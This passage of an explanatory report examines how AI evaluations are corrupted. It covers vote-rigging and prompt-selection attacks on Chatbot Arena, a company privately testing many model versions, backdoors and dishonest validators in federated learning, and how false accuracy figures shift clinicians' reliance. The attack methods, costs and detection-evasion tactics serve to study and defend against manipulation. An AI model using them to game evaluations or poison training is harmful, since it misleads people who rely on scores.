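The site could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before, since the attacker trains a separate detector for each prompt. If she needs a new detector for each of the 18,000 prompts, the same promotion costs about $39,600. But if the site checks only the prompts she votes on, she can repeat a prompt until the target appears and then vote. She then needs only 322 detectors, one per vote, which cost about $708. Min and colleagues' classifier also recognised models from their answers to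 prompts it had not trained on, which would make it even cheaper to get around this rule.

Another defence is to look for unusual voters by comparing each user's votes with those of ordinary users. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those battles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly wrong scores so that anyone who copies them stands out, but this would also mislead everyone else. In Min and colleagues' tests, an attacker who cast about a fifth of her votes honestly cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of her gain.

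Min and colleagues also tried discarding every vote for a model that, judging by past results, had less than a 30% chance of winning. The target still rose 6 or 7 places. The filter also discards honest votes for unlikely winners, which are needed to correct a wrong ranking.

The operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that no one had tried, since a careful attacker would look like an ordinary voter.

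### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also depend on a few votes that nobody rigged. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. On a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped first and second place, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

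Both votes recorded surprising defeats of GPT-4-1106-preview, by models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing both votes moved it from second place to first. Surprising results have the most influence in the Bradley-Terry model. A loss to an opponent that a model should beat 90% of the time pulls its score down nearly twice as hard as a loss to an equal.

Other rankings were harder to change. Changing the leader required removing 18 of 10,501 votes in a web design arena and 92 of 3,355 expert judgments on MT-bench, which uses 80 questions. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert judges and carefully written questions may explain the difference. A large lead also makes the top model hard to displace under any method.

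This is a worst case, because removing two votes at random would almost never change the order. Two votes also won't take a model from 43rd place to the top, so the result doesn't show that the whole ranking is arbitrary. But a company whose model leads by this little can't honestly claim to have the better one. A buyer would do better to treat the two as tied and choose on price or on a test of her own. LMArena also publishes rankings that allow for sampling error, which helps, but Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing a small share of the votes could, in some cases, end a model's sole lead in those rankings too.

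### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can also improve its rank by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million battles and 243 models, and reported that Chatbot Arena let a few large companies do this. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version repeats the number but attributes it to "one provider".

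Even if all 27 versions were identical, the best score would be too high. If each version had 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, chance would give each score a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 would be about 22 points too high on average. This error shrinks as the released model collects new votes. But real versions also differ, and the company gains a lasting advantage by comparing them to learn which style voters like. Choosing the best-scoring model is similar to choosing which test cases to disclose, but the selection is among models instead of test cases.

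Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received far more of the site's data than others. They estimate that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, got 29.7% between them. Companies can train their models on this data. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

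Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. They asked the site to publish the score of every version a company submits and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for instance to three.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which now also uses the name Arena, said it planned improvements but disputed several claims. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also objected that the 112% gain on ArenaHard is not evidence about Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge.

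The second objection is largely fair. Singh and colleagues named ArenaHard in their abstract, but they didn't show that the same training would improve a model's results with human voters by a similar amount. The first objection is weaker. Readers can't tell from a public policy allowing private testing whether a company tried one version or 27 before its score appeared.

### The Llama 4 that voters liked

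Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025, as reproduced by Willison, reported an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed it was the model Meta had released, but users of the public model soon noticed it lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the version on LMArena.

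LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and The Decoder wrote that this suggested Meta had tuned the model for the benchmark. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also added the public version to the ranking, and Neowin reported that it placed below rivals that were months old.

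Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models, and one of its executives denied that the company had manipulated its scores. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental".

The published votes show no sign of rigging, and the score may have been accurate for the model that earned it, but it was misleading evidence about the model people could download. Anyone who chose the downloadable model because of that score gave it a false pass, even though Meta hadn't altered the evaluation data.

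### What the site has changed since

Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on use when Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported their attack to it in August 2024. By January 2025 it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. After the Llama 4 dispute, it promised to update its rules. According to LMArena's September 2025 leaderboard policy, the site now records every change to its ranking method in a public log and lists only models that are generally available.

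The listing rule doesn't settle the dispute over private testing. A company can still keep its weaker versions' scores out of the ranking by never releasing those versions, which is the selection Singh and colleagues wanted to end. The rule also isn't new. The site replied to them that it had always published results only for publicly available models, yet it had ranked a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one Meta released.

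The growing number of votes has probably protected the main text leaderboard more than any rule has. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that it now has over 5 million votes, and that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. An attack that takes 10,000 votes on a leaderboard with 100,000 would therefore take about 500,000 on the text leaderboard. The site's code and search leaderboards still have only about 100,000 votes each.

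Fleisig and colleagues also describe two attacks against which they know of no protection. In the first, the attacker votes honestly but chooses prompts that suit her model. On a public set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models, the model Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when they added battles in Hungarian, its best language. As few as 500 prompts changed some ranks. The attacker doesn't need to identify any model, and because her votes are sincere, a search for strange voting would probably miss her.

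In the second attack, a company enters copies of a third model that usually beats a rival model but loses to the company's own. Ten copies raised one model by 15 places, though most gains were between 1 and 7. Both attacks together raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than 10. These were simulations too, and they assumed the site would accept ten near-identical models.

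The site could weaken the first attack by sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. To counter the second, Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

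## Dishonest validators who reject a sound model

In some forms of federated learning, validators vote on whether to keep a newly trained model, so a few dishonest validators may be able to get a good one rejected. Rigged votes can also push a chatbot down a public ranking, but people can still use it.

Federated learning lets many parties train one model without pooling their data. Hospitals might use it to build a shared model that reads tissue images when privacy rules keep each hospital's images in its own systems. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update containing only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

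Any client can send a poisoned update, and the server has little data to test the result on. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that data the server collected itself might not represent the variety of data the clients hold. One solution is to have clients act as validators, which test each new model on their private data and vote on it. Nobody else can inspect a validator's test data or labels, so a dishonest validator can make a sound model look bad by reporting a bad result, without needing adversarial examples.

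### How BaFFLe puts a model to the vote

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed an early voting scheme to catch backdoors. Validators vote on the combined model because a single client's update can leak information about its data, and some systems therefore hide individual updates even from the server. In each round, the server picks ten validators at random and sends them the new model along with the 21 it accepted most recently. Each validator does the following:

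1. For every class, it measures how often the new model misses images of that class in its own data, and how often the model wrongly assigns other images to it.
2. It subtracts these error rates from those of the previous model. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers that describe how the errors have shifted.
3. It makes the same comparison for each pair of consecutive models in the history, and calculates how isolated the new shift is from the earlier ones.
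4. It votes to reject if the new shift is more isolated than the last few accepted ones were on average.

In one experiment, the attacker taught the model to call cars "birds" if they stood in front of a striped background. None of the validators had such pictures, but the backdoor also changed the model's errors on ordinary images, and the validators could detect that change.

If at least q validators reject the new model, the server discards it and continues training from the previous one. This quorum, q, was five by default. Andreina and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10, split among 100 clients, and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters split among 3,550. On CIFAR-10, the validators rejected 2.1% to 2.9% of sound models and missed no poisoned ones. On FEMNIST, they made no mistakes. Asking the clients clearly helped, since a server working alone with a small share of the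 CIFAR-10 data rejected 11% to 19% of sound models.

The measured miss rate of zero may be too low, because the attacker poisoned only three rounds in each of five runs. The miss rate also depends on the scheme's settings. With a history of 11 models instead of 21, the scheme missed every attack on FEMNIST.

Andreina and colleagues warn that dishonest validators could block training by calling clean models suspicious, but report no experiment with such validators. They assume that fewer than half of the clients chosen in any round are dishonest. They calculate that the scheme can tolerate three dishonest validators out of ten if half of the honest validators also misjudge a poisoned model. Only three or four of the seven honest validators would then spot the poison, too few to meet the default quorum of five, so the poisoned model would be accepted. The server would have to lower the quorum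 to four, and the three dishonest validators would then need only one honest validator to err to get a sound model rejected.

### Three dishonest votes out of ten

Suppose that three of ten validators always vote the wrong way, and that each of the seven honest ones independently makes a mistake 5% of the time. If the server rejects an update when at least q validators vote against it, it will reject a sound update when at least q − 3 honest validators err, and accept a corrupted one when at least 8 − q of them err.

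With a quorum of three rejections, the three dishonest validators can veto any model. With a quorum of four, they need at least one of the seven honest validators to reject a sound model by mistake. Each honest validator has a 5% chance of doing so, which makes the probability of at least one mistake 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. With a quorum of five, they need at least two mistakes. The probability of exactly one is about 26%, so the probability of two or more is about 4.4%.

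| Rejections needed | Chance of rejecting a sound update | Chance of accepting a corrupted update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 30% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | 100% |

A quorum of five or six looks reasonable, depending on which mistake is worse. But the table's figures are for exactly three dishonest validators in every round, and a random draw doesn't guarantee that. If 30% of a large pool of clients is dishonest, a committee of ten has three dishonest members on average, but about 15% of the time it has five or more, enough to veto an update by themselves when the quorum is five. Averaged over all possible committees, a committee with that quorum would reject about 22% of sound updates instead of 4.4%.

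### Honest mistakes that come together

The calculation also assumes that honest validators make mistakes independently of one another. Differences in local data make this unlikely. If several hospitals with unusual patients contribute to the same round, the combined model's errors may shift in a way that looks suspicious to every other hospital at once.

Suppose honest validators make no mistakes in nine rounds out of ten, but in the tenth each has a 50% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 5%. At a quorum of five, the server now rejects 9.4% of sound updates, about twice as many as before, and accepts 7.7% of corrupted ones, about 20 times as many.

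BaFFLe's results suggest that validators' mistakes cluster. If its ten validators had erred independently, each would have had to reject nearly one sound model in five for the group to reject 2% to 3% of them. Lowering the quorum to three would then have pushed false rejections above 25%, but Andreina and colleagues report only a slight increase at low quorums. It seems more likely that a few updates looked wrong to many validators. At the default quorum, three dishonest validators would raise false rejections to nearly 40% if the others made independent mistakes at that rate, but the increase would be much smaller if the mistakes clustered.

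A filter can also make repeated mistakes about the same participants. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) describes an intrusion detection system for oil company networks that filters updates by size instead of by vote. At its strictest setting, it rejected 43.5% of honest updates. It accepted 82.4% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical data, but only 33.7% from the third with the least typical data. A looser setting accepted over 99% from both groups and produced a slightly better model, even when some sites sent sabotaged updates.

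Some voting schemes reject many sound updates even when everyone is honest. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, compared their own scheme with two older ones on images of colon tissue, divided among 20 simulated institutions. VBFL, introduced in *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021), rejected 10% of honest updates when the institutions had different mixes of data and 40% when they had similar ones. The other scheme, LBFL, rejected 81% and 50% respectively. With different mixes of data and no attack, the model trained under LBFL reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for a model trained with no defence. Abed and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older schemes did worse, but they loosened both schemes' settings for the tests with different mixes.

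### What an attacker gains from a rejection

The simplest gain for dishonest validators is delay. If the server rejects 30% of sound updates, training takes about 1.4 times as many rounds. BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 model needed 10,000 clean rounds to stabilise, so at that rejection rate it would have needed about 14,300.

A rejection also keeps the older model in place, which helps an attacker who has already planted a backdoor in it. In Andreina and colleagues' experiments, backdoors planted early in training faded within about a round as the model went on learning. An attacker who could veto the following updates might preserve such a backdoor, but Andreina and colleagues didn't test this.

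In a scheme that judges participants separately, dishonest validators may target a rival. Abed and colleagues describe "bad-mouthing", in which validators reject a competitor's valid updates to ruin its reputation. The competitor then loses its influence over the shared model, and the attackers may collect a larger share of any rewards. The model also loses the competitor's data, so it gets worse for everyone who remains.

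The attacker may even want people to lose confidence in the validation. An operator tired of false alarms could raise the quorum from four to seven. This would nearly eliminate the false alarms in the table, but the server would accept 30% of corrupted updates. This motive is plausible, but none of these studies tests whether operators would react that way.

An attacker may not need any votes to block training. Kabir and colleagues point out that if validators judge only the combined model, someone can poison it in every round, and honest validators will keep rejecting it. If 10 of 100 clients are dishonest and the server picks 10 at random to train in each round, about 67% of rounds will include at least one dishonest client. Rejecting a poisoned model is correct, but it discards the work of every honest client in that round.

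### Experiments with dishonest validators

In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make false votes expensive. Each voter stakes digital tokens before testing the combined model on its own data. An honest voter rejects the model if its score falls by more than 5% from the last round. The majority decides whether to accept the model, and voters in the minority lose their stakes to the majority.

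In a simulation, 50 clients trained a model to predict loan defaults. All the clients that supplied updates were honest, so the dishonest voters were attacking sound models. These voters were repeatedly outvoted and ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds, after which the system expelled them.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a rational attacker would vote honestly, and they assume honest votes in their later experiments. But their proof covers only gains and losses in tokens. A company that would profit from delaying a rival's model might be willing to lose its stake. The scheme also rewards dishonest voters if they win a majority. With six dishonest voters out of ten, each of the six would gain two-thirds of a stake, while the four honest voters and all the clients that trained the model would lose theirs.

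Abed and colleagues test false rejection most directly. In their scheme, each institution publishes a fingerprint of its update and four numbers giving the size of the changes in different parts of the model. A committee of four to six validators then checks the update in two ways:

- **Size.** Each validator compares the four numbers with the median of the other updates it holds. The update fails if at least two of them are more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it.
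- **Direction.** The update fails if it pushes the model clearly the opposite way from the other updates.

Validators must publish the measurements behind their votes. Anyone can recompute the size check from public data, and the system permanently removes a validator whose vote contradicts its own measurements.

When 3, 6 or 9 of the 20 institutions rejected every update they received, the system removed all of them and none of the honest institutions. With nine attackers, the final model reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 77.6% without an attack. The system handled this crude attack well, but a more careful attacker would publish a false direction score to match its vote, which outsiders can't check because they don't hold the updates. The rejected institution can challenge the vote and force the validator to reveal its evidence, but loses reputation if the challenge fails. Abed and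 colleagues did not report testing this kind of attacker.

Removing dishonest validators also leaves fewer honest institutions to outvote the remaining attackers. In one test, six institutions cast false votes and four others sent subtly poisoned updates. The system removed all six false voters but none of the four poisoners, and it suspended four honest institutions. That left ten institutions, four of which were sending poisoned updates, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

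Attackers can also cause false rejections without casting a false vote, by changing what validators compare each update with. When 8 of the 20 institutions sent updates with every change reversed, the system excluded 11% of honest updates. When ten did so, the median used for comparison pointed the wrong way, and the system excluded 96% of honest updates. Accuracy fell to 13.2%.

FLShield is harder to block outright, because it ranks the candidate models and always keeps the top half. Kabir and colleagues tested validators that altered their reports to get poisoned updates accepted. In the worst case, this reduced both the share of poisoned updates the system caught and the share of honest ones it kept by 10%. They didn't test validators whose only aim was to reject honest updates. Because the cut is fixed, FLShield also leaves out roughly half of the updates even when every client is honest.

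### Correct calculations on false test data

Most newer schemes still assume a limit on the number of dishonest participants. *FIDELIS* (2025) requires more than half of the clients to approve an update, and assumes that dishonest clients are a minority. With ten voters, five rejections are enough to block an update, the same as BaFFLe's default. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) assumes that less than a third of its checking committee is dishonest. In *DICE* (2026), validators commit to their results before anyone reveals them, so they can't copy each other's results, but they can still agree on a false result in advance.

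Other schemes control how validators carry out the test. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), the test runs inside a protected part of the client's computer, so the client can't change the program. But the client still supplies the test data, and if it swaps the labels on its images, the program will correctly calculate that a sound model performs badly. *CrowdGuard* therefore adds a step to limit the effect of manipulated votes. *SLVR* (2025), which uses cryptography to test updates on clients' private data, also allows for some of that data being malicious. PoCQ avoids the problem by judging updates without test data, but it can't detect poisoned updates that look like ordinary ones.

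### False alarms after deployment

A sound model can also be wrongly rejected after it goes into use. Operators often run a monitor for drift, meaning changes in the incoming data that could make the model unreliable. When the monitor raises an alarm, they may retrain the model or take it out of service.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how an attacker could trigger such an alarm while the real data is stable. The attacker feeds in examples that seem to come from a new situation, and the system adapts to a change that hasn't happened. If a false alarm led a sound spam filter to retrain on these examples, the filter could become weak, much as in the dictionary attack described earlier.

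Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but may hide real changes. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) that common monitors already miss some patterns of real drift, which an attacker could exploit to keep a failing model in service. An operator who receives an alarm can test the model on fresh cases with labels from a trusted source before retraining it. If accuracy hasn't fallen, the model can stay in use while she finds out where the strange data came from.

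## How a false accuracy figure changes people's trust

A corrupted test does harm only when people act on the false score, so the harm depends partly on how much weight they give accuracy figures. Trust is a belief about how good a model is, whereas reliance is what a person does with its output, such as changing a diagnosis to match it.

How much people say they trust advice doesn't always match how much they rely on it. In *Do as AI say*, physicians read chest X-rays alongside advice from human experts, some of it labeled as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, but wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whichever label it had. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations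 than in correct ones, yet they accepted half of the incorrect ones.

People can rely on a model too much or too little. To measure this, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where a person's first answer differs from the model's. Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person refuses. A false pass would probably increase over-reliance, and a false fail would probably increase under-reliance.

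### Predicting second dates

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran an early set of experiments on how laypeople respond to accuracy figures. Participants read about 40 real speed-dating events, including how one dater had rated the other. For each event, they did the following:

1. They predicted whether the dater would want to see the other person again.
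2. They saw the model's prediction, with a reminder of its stated accuracy if they had received a figure.
3. They kept or changed their own prediction.

After 20 events, a screen showed them how accurate they and the model had been so far. They got no feedback on individual predictions.

The agreement fraction is the share of events on which the participant's final prediction matched the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the model's prediction. Someone who first disagrees on 8 of 20 events and switches on 3 has a switch fraction of 37.5% and an agreement fraction of 75%. Yin and colleagues call both fractions trust, though they measure reliance. They also asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 10, and the ratings showed a similar pattern.

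In the first experiment, 1,994 people either read that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or read no figure. Before the feedback screen, those who had read 90% or 95% followed the model noticeably more often than the others. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer and 3.6% of the variation in how often they agreed with it, so most of the differences between people had other causes. Paying participants 10 cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect.

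The accuracy figures participants saw were true. Yin and colleagues had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 other daters but made identical predictions for the 40 events, so they could vary the stated figure without manipulating the test data. Still, someone who reads a score from a rigged test is in much the same position as these participants, because both see a number and can't inspect the data behind it.

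### When the model does worse than its stated figure

The feedback screen in the first experiment always reported that the model had been right 80% of the time. After participants saw it, the accuracy figure they had read earlier accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching and 0.7% in agreement. On average, people in every group, including those who had read 95%, followed the model more than before the feedback, although the increase in switching was not statistically significant in three of the ten groups.

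The most likely reason people followed the model more is that they compared it with themselves. Only 3.4% of participants had been at least as accurate as the model, so most had learned that it was better than they were, and following it more was sensible. A person can therefore discover that an accuracy figure was too high and still rely on the model more than she did when she believed the figure.

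Two further experiments varied the model's record as well as its stated accuracy.

| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect of the stated figure after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller, but still significant |
| Second | Some of a group of 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | Not significant |
| Second | The rest of the 757 | 60% or 90% | 100% | Significant |
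| Third | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Substantial at all three levels |

The second and third experiments seem to conflict on what happens when a model gets only 55% right. Yin and colleagues suggest that the gap between 60% and 90% was too small to detect an effect with that many participants, while the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough. If so, a very poor record weakens the influence of the stated figure but does not remove it.

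Trying a model on 20 cases can expose only a large exaggeration of its accuracy. A model that is 90% accurate makes at least four mistakes in 20 cases about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against a claim of 90%. A score of 55% is strong evidence, because a 90% accurate model would do that badly less than once in 10,000 such trials. The weak spam filter from the first section is 90% accurate but scores 95% on a corrupted test. A user who tries it on 20 emails should expect two mistakes, but a filter that really is 95% accurate makes two or more about 26% of the time, so two mistakes would be weak evidence against the 95% figure.

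A short trial can also turn people against a sound model. A filter with 97% true accuracy has a 12% chance of making two or more mistakes in its first 20 emails, which would put its observed accuracy at 90% or lower.

### Low figures and bad descriptions

The studies found different effects from a low accuracy figure. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that any stated accuracy, even 50%, raised people's trust in the machine in a deception-detection task. In the speed-dating experiment, people who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had no figure. The difference in tasks may partly explain this. People may also not work out what a percentage means, since the 50% figure had almost no effect when the deception-detection study also explained the accuracy as a frequency.

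Telling people that an AI performs badly doesn't necessarily lower their expectations of it. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), researchers told some participants that an AI would make them worse at telling letters apart. These participants still expected to do better with the AI, which didn't actually exist. A vague warning like this is easier to dismiss than a failed test, so a falsified failing result could well lower expectations more.

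### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Most research with clinicians varies the AI's advice without telling them how accurate the AI is. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* explains that its researchers withheld the accuracy figure partly to avoid influencing how often physicians accepted suggestions. The evidence on how inflated accuracy claims affect professionals is therefore mostly indirect.

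The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the closest case, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

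A company could create the same impression by demonstrating only cases its model gets right. However, the researchers compared each reader's results on right and wrong suggestions, so their figures don't show how much the ten perfect cases contributed.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports on a study that used 60 mammograms, 14 of which had AI suggestions that missed a cancer. On those 14, the typical reader found 39% of the cancers, compared with 71% without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also spent less time looking at those mammograms.

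*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice from their patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. The AI had supposedly sorted 60 fictitious patients into two groups, one highly sensitive to a drug and one less so. In fact, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

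The physicians made the AI look right by giving the drug to more of the patients it had labelled "highly sensitive". At those treatment rates, about 19 of these 30 patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30. A doctor would have to compare only the treated patients in each group to see that the label was uninformative.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not the physicians gave them the drug. The physicians still gave the useless drug to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although the correct rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have assumed that someone had validated the system. The disease was invented and the physicians had no other information, so deferring to the system was not entirely unreasonable.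 In the first experiment, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability didn't predict how often they gave the drug.

Telling clinicians how accurate a model is may help them judge its advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped, and it didn't test the effect of a false benchmark figure.

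### Clinicians who ignore right advice

Other studies find that people rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, which is a mistake when both come partly from the same scan. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to accept it.

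The same people can both over-rely and under-rely on advice. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model, but they adopted its advice only 64.3% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong. Whether a study finds too much or too little reliance depends on whether the advice it uses is mostly wrong or mostly right.

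Expertise probably also matters. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* barely changed their answers, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. They were specialists classifying images in their own field, whereas the nurses who accepted half of the wrong recommendations were judging short primary care cases.

Studies also conflict on how people respond to visible errors. Earlier research on "algorithm aversion", which Yin and colleagues cite, found that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms human judgment. Yin and colleagues' own participants learned that the model had been wrong on one event in five and followed it more. But they never saw a particular mistake. They saw two percentages side by side, and the model's was usually higher. *The guarded engagement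 loop* notes that later work has found that responses to errors vary more than the early studies implied.

### What a pass is worth when some tests are rigged

Suppose half of all candidate models are sound, and an unrigged test passes 95% of sound models and 5% of weak ones. The table shows the results for 2,000 models in three cases: no tests are rigged, one test in ten is rigged to pass every model, and one in ten is rigged to fail every model.

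| Tests | Sound / weak models that pass | Sound share of passes | Sound / weak models that fail | Sound share of fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 950 / 50 | 95% | 50 / 950 | 5% |
| One in ten rigged to pass | 955 / 145 | 86.8% | 45 / 855 | 5% |
| One in ten rigged to fail | 855 / 45 | 95% | 145 / 955 | 13.2% |

In the second row, the 200 rigged tests pass 100 sound models and 100 weak ones. The other 1,800 tests pass 855 sound models and 45 weak ones. A reader who sees only the word "pass" should be about 87% confident that the model is sound. If a share r of tests is rigged to pass, her confidence should be

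(0.95 + 0.05r) / (1 + r)

With one test in 100 rigged, this is 94.1%. With half of them rigged, it is 65%.

These figures assume that cheats rig tests regardless of the model's quality. A provider with a sound model has little need to cheat, so the rigged tests may all involve weak models. In that case, 200 weak models pass by cheating and 40 by luck, alongside 950 sound ones, so only about 80% of the models that pass are sound. Likewise, if saboteurs target only sound models, about 20% of the models that fail are sound.

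The starting share of sound models matters even more. If only one candidate in ten is sound, a pass on an unrigged test justifies 68% confidence that the model is sound. If one test in ten is rigged to pass every model, that confidence should fall to 42%, so a model that passes is more likely to be weak than sound.

Even if honest tests made no mistakes, 100 weak models would still pass rigged tests, and together with the 1,000 sound models that pass, this limits confidence that a passing model is sound to 91%. Repeating the test under the same party's control helps little, because someone who rigged the first test can rig the second. Two passes raise confidence from 87% to only 90%, whereas a second pass on a test that the reader knows to be honest raises it to over 99%.

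The same kind of second test can restore trust in a sound model that failed because its first test was rigged. If no tests are rigged, a model that fails the first test and passes the second has a 50% chance of being sound. If one in ten first tests was rigged to fail every model and the second test is known not to be rigged, the chance is 74%.

### Why honest providers lose credit

The 87% figure is an average over 900 honest passes and 200 rigged ones. An honest pass justifies 95% confidence, while a rigged pass justifies only 50% because it carries no information. A reader who can't tell them apart has to place 87% confidence in both, which is about 8 points too low for each honest provider and about 37 points too high for each cheat.

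This loss can change decisions. Suppose a clinic would lose nine times as much from using a weak model as it would gain from using a sound one. It should then use a model only if it is at least 90% confident that the model is sound. A pass justifies that confidence when no tests are rigged, but not when one in ten is rigged to pass. In that case, the clinic should turn down every model whose only evidence is a pass, including the 855 sound ones that passed unrigged tests.

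The loss depends on how much cheating readers suspect. If cheating is common but nobody suspects it, readers keep their 95% confidence and use too many weak models. Honest providers lose the same 8 points if readers think that one provider in ten cheats, even when none does. Readers also have reasons other than cheating to discount scores. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) finds that medical imaging studies often use too few cases to support their claims that one model outperforms another.

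An honest provider can't regain trust by reporting a higher score, because a cheat can report the same one. An honest provider needs evidence that a cheat couldn't produce, such as passing a test on new cases that an outside tester drew after the provider had committed to its model.

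## What assurance standards and law require of test data

A company that wants other people to rely on its model has to give them an assurance argument, which consists of a claim, evidence for it, and reasons to believe the evidence. For the weak spam filter from the first section, the claim is that it will sort at least 95% of emails correctly in use, and the evidence is a score of 950 out of 1,000. The reasons are that the test emails resemble the ones it will sort in use, that their labels are right, that the filter never trained on them, and that nobody has tampered with the emails, the labels or the scoring program.

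Readers usually see only the claim and the score. If someone has relabelled 50 emails, the filter did score 950, but the argument relies on an unwritten reason that is false.

Hiring an outside validator doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the provider sends her the filter and the test set, and she runs the test, gets 950 and signs a certificate. Although she is independent of the model, since she didn't build the filter and gains nothing if it passes, her evidence isn't independent, because every email and label came from the company that wants the pass. She would catch an invented score or a bug in the company's scoring program, but not changed labels, missing cases or leaked questions, since her copy of the test has the same faults. By the calculation in the last section, a second pass on data that the same party controls adds little confidence.

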